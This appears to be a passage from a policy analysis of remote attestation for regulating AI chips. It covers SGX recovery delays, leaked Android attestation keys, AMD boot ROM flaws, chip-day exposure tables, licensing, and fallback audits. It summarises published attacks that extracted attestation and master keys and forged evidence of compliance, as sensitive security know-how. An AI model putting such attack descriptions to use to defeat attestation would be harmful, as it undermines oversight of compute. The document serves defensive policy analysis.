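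AMD later adopted version-bound keys, using the hash chain described earlier. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains that the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have a version number from 0 to 255, and that all three numbers affect the final key. A microcode fix like the one for EntrySign therefore changes the key too.

Under the 2019 proposal, AMD's server would calculate each processor's keys from that processor's fused secret, so AMD would have to keep a record of all those secrets. Anyone who stole the record could impersonate every processor in it. A regulator should prefer a scheme in which the manufacturer stores only public keys.

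Trusted Platform Modules, the separate root-of-trust chips in many computers, now have a comparable feature. In modules that support it, the main key changes automatically whenever the firmware changes, and the module's bootloader certifies the new key. For modules without it, the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes a challenge whose answer includes the firmware version, so a verifier can check whether an update went through. This would catch an owner who skipped the update, but probably not one who had taken over the firmware, because that firmware could use the permanent key to sign a false version number.

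### How long recovery has taken in practice

Intel built SGX to recover from flaws through updates and version-bound keys. In their survey *SoK* (better known as SGX.Fail), van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how well this worked. They collected the start-up firmware updates published by six computer manufacturers and worked out when each manufacturer shipped Intel's fixes for six well-known SGX vulnerabilities.

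The typical manufacturer took a median of 52 days to release an update after a flaw was disclosed. HP's median was 25 days and Lenovo's was 125. Recovery was slower than these figures suggest, because they leave out products that never received a fix and count only the days until updates were released, not until they were installed.

Operating-system updates often arrived sooner than firmware updates. Microsoft released fixes for three of the six vulnerabilities within a week of disclosure. But the processor derived its version-bound keys before the operating system started, so a fix loaded by the operating system could not change the version in the attestation. The machine still counted as out of date until its manufacturer supplied new start-up firmware. Intel has since given operating systems a way to raise the version on some SGX platforms.

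Intel was also slow to stop trusting vulnerable machines. On 9 August 2022 it disclosed flaws that let an attacker read protected data. Two months later, its attestation service still gave affected machines its best rating, "TRUSTED". Intel planned to change this by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues contacted the company, it brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

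#### Two services that relied on SGX

During that gap, the researchers bought a vulnerable server, registered it with Secret Network (the blockchain that Chuang and colleagues also broke into with TEE.fail) and extracted the network's master key. The network's developers then blocked new registrations from the affected types of processor and moved to a new master key. These changes protected future transactions, but anyone who had already copied the old key could still decrypt earlier ones, going back to 2020.

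A regulator would have much the same trouble with usage reports. A patch and a new key make a chip's next report credible, but reports from before the patch remain doubtful. To find out what the chip did before then, the regulator would need records from another source, such as the site's electricity meter.

A service that tolerates old versions can be broken by an old attack. CyberLink's PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. Few home users install start-up firmware updates, and the program worked on machines that Intel's service rated out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues used an attack published years earlier to take an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. With that key, they obtained the disc keys outside SGX and could play a protected disc on a computer without SGX.

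AI chips may be easier to update than home computers, because they have far fewer owners and those owners employ administrators. But if many honest owners are late to update, a regulator still has to decide whether to cut them off or keep accepting evidence that others can forge.

#### Leaked Android keys

Google has had to recover from leaked keys rather than flawed processors. Android phones use attestation to show apps that the phone's software is genuine. From Android 8.0, manufacturers had to install an attestation key that Google supplied for each batch of phones, according to the Google Security Blog (2019). Android's compatibility rules, which Unplugged's *Keys and credentials* reproduces, require enough phones to share a key that nobody can use it to identify an individual phone.

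Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how keys stored without encryption, in a format meant only for testing, ended up on production phones. People who modify their phones copied the keys and traded them. Google looks for signs that a key has leaked and publishes a list of revoked keys, which verifiers are supposed to check. Community reports suggest that a traded key often works for a few days to a couple of weeks.

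Revoking a shared key also harms owners who did nothing wrong, because every phone in the batch starts to fail the check and its owner can lose services such as digital car keys. Revocation can also take effect late. Chan's *Store certificate revocation status locally* changed Android's code so that a device without an internet connection can accept certificates it found to be unrevoked within the past 30 days.

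*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, March 2022) announced a different approach, Remote Key Provisioning. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer records only the public half in the factory. The phone later uses the private half to request certificates for temporary attestation keys from Google's server. These certificates generally last no more than two months, and the server can refuse to issue new ones to a phone that runs software with a known compromise. Verifiers then stop trusting that phone once its existing certificates expire, even if they never check a revocation list.

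This works only if the server can tell what software the phone runs. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes introducing DICE in phases. In the early phase, a key in the phone's secure area signs the requests without a chain of measurements behind it, so altered firmware might still pass as patched. In later phases, the phone uses DICE, and only the boot ROM, or an extension of it, can reach the hardware key.

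The change has taken years. Android 12 made the new scheme optional, and Bires wrote that Android 13 would require it, but A-SIT Plus gives Android 15 as the first version that does. In January 2026, Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* reported that the switch was still under way and that services still trusted phones with the older keys. Even a planned change of certificates can lock out honest users. Google introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and remotely provisioned phones used it exclusively from 10 April, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. A service that hadn't installed the new root by then would have rejected genuine phones.

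Regulators of AI chips could avoid one of Google's difficulties. A register has to tell chips apart, so each chip can have its own key, which regulators could revoke without affecting anyone else. But they would find leaks harder to spot. Google can notice a leaked key because many people use it at once, whereas a smuggler would use a copied key on only one decoy.

### What a delay costs in computing power

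An illustrative calculation turns these delays into computing power. Suppose a flaw in 100,000 chips lets their owners falsify usage reports. The vendor needs 90 days to release a fix, and the regulator gives owners another 30 days to install it. The total is

100,000 × (90 + 30) = 12 million chip-days without assurance

That is enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at the earlier estimate of 2.9 million H100 chip-days per run. The table shows the same calculation for the delays that van Schaik and colleagues recorded.

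| Delay, applied to 100,000 chips | Days | Chip-days without assurance | Runs of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median SGX update, plus 30 days to install it | 82 | 8.2 million | 2.8 |
| Intel's 2022 recovery, earliest platforms | 112 | 11.2 million | 3.9 |
| Illustrative case | 120 | 12 million | 4.1 |
| Intel's 2022 recovery, as first planned | 210 | 21 million | 7.2 |

These totals are upper limits, because most owners would not exploit the flaw and many would patch early. A dishonest owner with 5,000 of the chips would get 600,000 chip-days in the illustrative case, about a fifth of a run.

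The sum can also be too low because it starts on the day the regulator learns of the flaw. An owner with 5,000 chips who had found the flaw a year earlier would have had another 1.8 million chip-days, bringing the total to most of what a run requires.

A regime with 100,000 flawed chips would have to recover within 29 days to keep the total below one run. All the delays in the table are much longer. The alternative is for fewer chips to share a flaw. If recovery took 120 days, one run would require about 24,000 flawed chips, so a fleet of several unrelated designs would be safer than one that relied on a single root of trust.

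#### If AI finds the bugs

AI systems that can find and exploit vulnerabilities would lengthen the exposed period by letting owners exploit a flaw sooner. The 2026 attack on AMD's Milan processors suggests how long the difficulty of analysis has delayed attacks until now. AMD disclosed the underlying boot ROM flaw in November 2021, in a bulletin with no technical details. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, nobody had shown whether an attacker could exploit it in practice. The researchers had to reverse-engineer the firmware to find the cause, and they reported a working attack to AMD in January 2026, more than four years after the bulletin. AMD then asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, another 126 days.

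A tool that could do the same analysis in a few weeks would remove most of those four years. A vendor could also use the tool to find bugs before shipping a chip or to write patches faster. But faster analysis doesn't make owners install updates, and it can't repair a boot ROM already in the silicon. Better tools would therefore probably shorten the time to a working attack more than the time to recovery. A regulator would be wise to assume that exploitation starts the day a vendor publishes a bulletin or patch, since either can show attackers where to look.

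### The owner who refuses to patch

The exposure calculation assumes that owners install the fix by the deadline, but some will have a reason not to. A regime that only collects reports can refuse a chip's old evidence and mark the chip as non-compliant. The chip still runs as well as before, so any penalty has to come from outside it, such as a fine or a refusal to sell the owner more chips. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, which was close to passage in December 2026, would work this way. They would put pressure on a cloud provider that wants next year's GPUs, but hardly any on a smuggler.

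Marking the chips at least limits the uncertainty. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips never update, the regulator knows which ones they are, and an inspector could start with them. Together, those 2,000 chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A licensing regime has more power because it can let permission lapse. The authority renews licences only for chips that have proved they raised their minimum version. With the eight-day licences in Petrie's example, a chip whose owner refused to patch would stop working within about eight days of full use, unless the owner had saved licences.

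A regulator can force owners to repair a flaw in the measurement code or the usage reports by refusing to renew their licences until they do. If the bug defeats the licence check itself, the owner no longer needs renewals, and the regulator has to rely on fines and inspections.

Temporary certificates like Google's fall between the two. Within two months, a chip whose owner refuses to patch it can no longer prove anything, even if the verifiers do nothing, but it can still compute.

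### Flaws that no update repairs

A boot ROM flaw is permanent, but a regime can sometimes tolerate it. On its own, the flaw in AMD's Milan processors gave an owner only the key for the lowest version, which a careful verifier would reject. But Buhren and Krachenfels's voltage glitch had already defeated such version checks in 2021 for anyone with physical access, which every owner has, and the 2026 attack defeated them with software alone.

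A regulator can't tell which owners have copied a fused secret, because software-only extraction may leave no trace. The regulator can either revoke every chip of that model or accept that some of the evidence it receives may be forged.

A better design could allow a compromised root secret to be replaced. *T-Edge* (2024), which proposes a security design for small computers outside data centres, notes that this depends on where the device stores the secret. Replacement is infeasible if the secret is in fuses and the designers left no spare ones. If it is in battery-backed memory, the service that issues keys can erase it and write a new one, in some cases remotely.

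For AI chips, this would help only if the vendor had also closed the route through which the secret leaked. If a boot ROM flaw exposed the old secret, it would expose the new one too. Remote replacement is also risky because, after a leak, the device requesting a new secret may be a decoy holding the old one. This matters less to an ordinary device owner, but an inspector would have to replace the secret with the chip physically present. A dead battery would also erase a legitimate chip's identity.

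#### The price of revoking a whole model

Revoking a chip model hurts every honest customer who bought it. At the illustrative price of $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, and the manufacturer might not have that many to sell. Suspending the chips would cost less. If each rents for an assumed $2 an hour, their owners would lose $4.8 million a day, or about $576 million over a 120-day recovery.

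These sums make the threat to revoke less credible. Owners who expect the regulator to back down have less reason to patch on time or to fear getting caught. Baker and colleagues accept that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced, but a government would find it hard to order the replacement if its own companies and researchers depended on the chips.

The regulator could instead stop accepting remote evidence from the affected chip model while letting the chips run under other checks. Whether that is enough depends on which checks already exist when the flaw becomes known.

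### Fallbacks

#### Separate keys for each batch

Giving each small group of chips its own key limits what a thief gains by stealing one key. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend this for PowerDVD, so that its maker could revoke one group's disc keys without affecting everyone else's.

For the same reason, Petrie proposes giving different batches of chips different licensing keys. If a stolen key unlocked only 1,000 chips, those chips would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

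Separate keys for each batch don't protect against a design flaw, because every batch has it. They also don't help with device keys, which are already unique to each chip. They mainly help against leaks at the vendor or the licensing authority.

#### Monitors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that they consider largely independent. One layer is the chip's own security features. Two use separate devices (network taps and sensors), and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. In a full version of the scheme, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so a bug in the root of trust would remove one of the six layers.

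Separate devices are also easier to replace. If a tap has a flaw, the regulator can replace it and leave the GPU in place. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps and sensors could be the best way to make insecure chips verifiable.

Independence between layers matters more than their number. Suppose a power meter would miss a violation 30% of the time and staff interviews would miss it 40% of the time. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 12% of the time. If one dishonest site manager can tamper with the meter and coach the staff, both could miss it as much as 30% of the time.

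A backdoor inserted at the factory could make two layers fail together. Inspectors would probably need their own trusted cluster of AI chips to check declared work against sensor readings, and the backdoor could affect those chips as well as the owner's. An owner can't exploit a firmware bug in the inspectors' chips if the inspectors keep them locked up.

Most of this is still a plan. Baker and colleagues write in their July 2025 paper that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that both the chip-based and device-based layers will probably be possible to circumvent until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

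#### Site audits

If a device key is stolen, the chip's signatures no longer prove where it is, but a physical audit can still establish its location. An inspector who finds a registered chip in its rack knows where it is without trusting any signature, and checking a small random sample of chips is enough to expose a large diversion.

However, an audit shows only where a chip was on one day. With predictable visits every 90 days, an owner could move 5,000 chips out after one visit and bring them back before the next, gaining up to 450,000 chip-days of use elsewhere. Unannounced visits make this much riskier for the owner. Audits are also poor at showing what a chip computed between visits, so they can't replace usage reports without meters or other records.

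The regulator needs these fallbacks running before a vendor announces a flaw. If it starts hiring inspectors and installing meters only afterward, each month of preparation adds 3 million chip-days to the illustrative total.

### Are imperfect mechanisms worth mandating?

Supporters of a mandate don't need the mechanism to be unbreakable. If chips are checked after delivery, a smuggler has to find or buy an attack, may have to repeat it after each update if keys are tied to the firmware version, and runs some risk of discovery. The added expense, effort and risk could deter a trader who deals in a few hundred chips, even if they wouldn't deter a state laboratory.

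The trade in leaked Android keys gives this argument some support. A-SIT Plus notes that Google often revokes traded keys so quickly that many offers are effectively scams, and that stealing and using keys at scale is costly. Google has an easier job than a chip regulator would, though, because phone enthusiasts share keys in public, where Google can find them, and few have as much money at stake as a chip smuggler.

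Critics answer that a mandated mechanism adds code, keys and servers that honest owners must then depend on. A licensing authority that lost its signing key could permanently disable working chips. A hostile government that broke into the authority could refuse licences to a rival's data centres. Even a register of chip locations would help thieves find valuable hardware. Baker and colleagues share some of these worries. They warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

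These objections are much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. A chip like the H100 already has a device key and signs reports, so a timed challenge adds little that an attacker could use. A remote shutdown mechanism, however, gives attackers a new way to disable an entire fleet. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require shutdown mechanisms, which makes the objection to that bill much weaker.

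A location check can still do harm if officials trust it too much. A government that cut its inspections because every chip passed its remote checks would be worse off after a key leak than one that had never mandated the checks. Intel's service kept rating vulnerable machines as trusted for months after their flaws became public. A mandate could guard against this by setting in advance how long a vendor has to release a patch, when verifiers must refuse the old version, and which audits begin if no patch is possible. Those deadlines would be much harder to set after a flaw appeared, when the owners of 100,000 chips would all be asking for more time.
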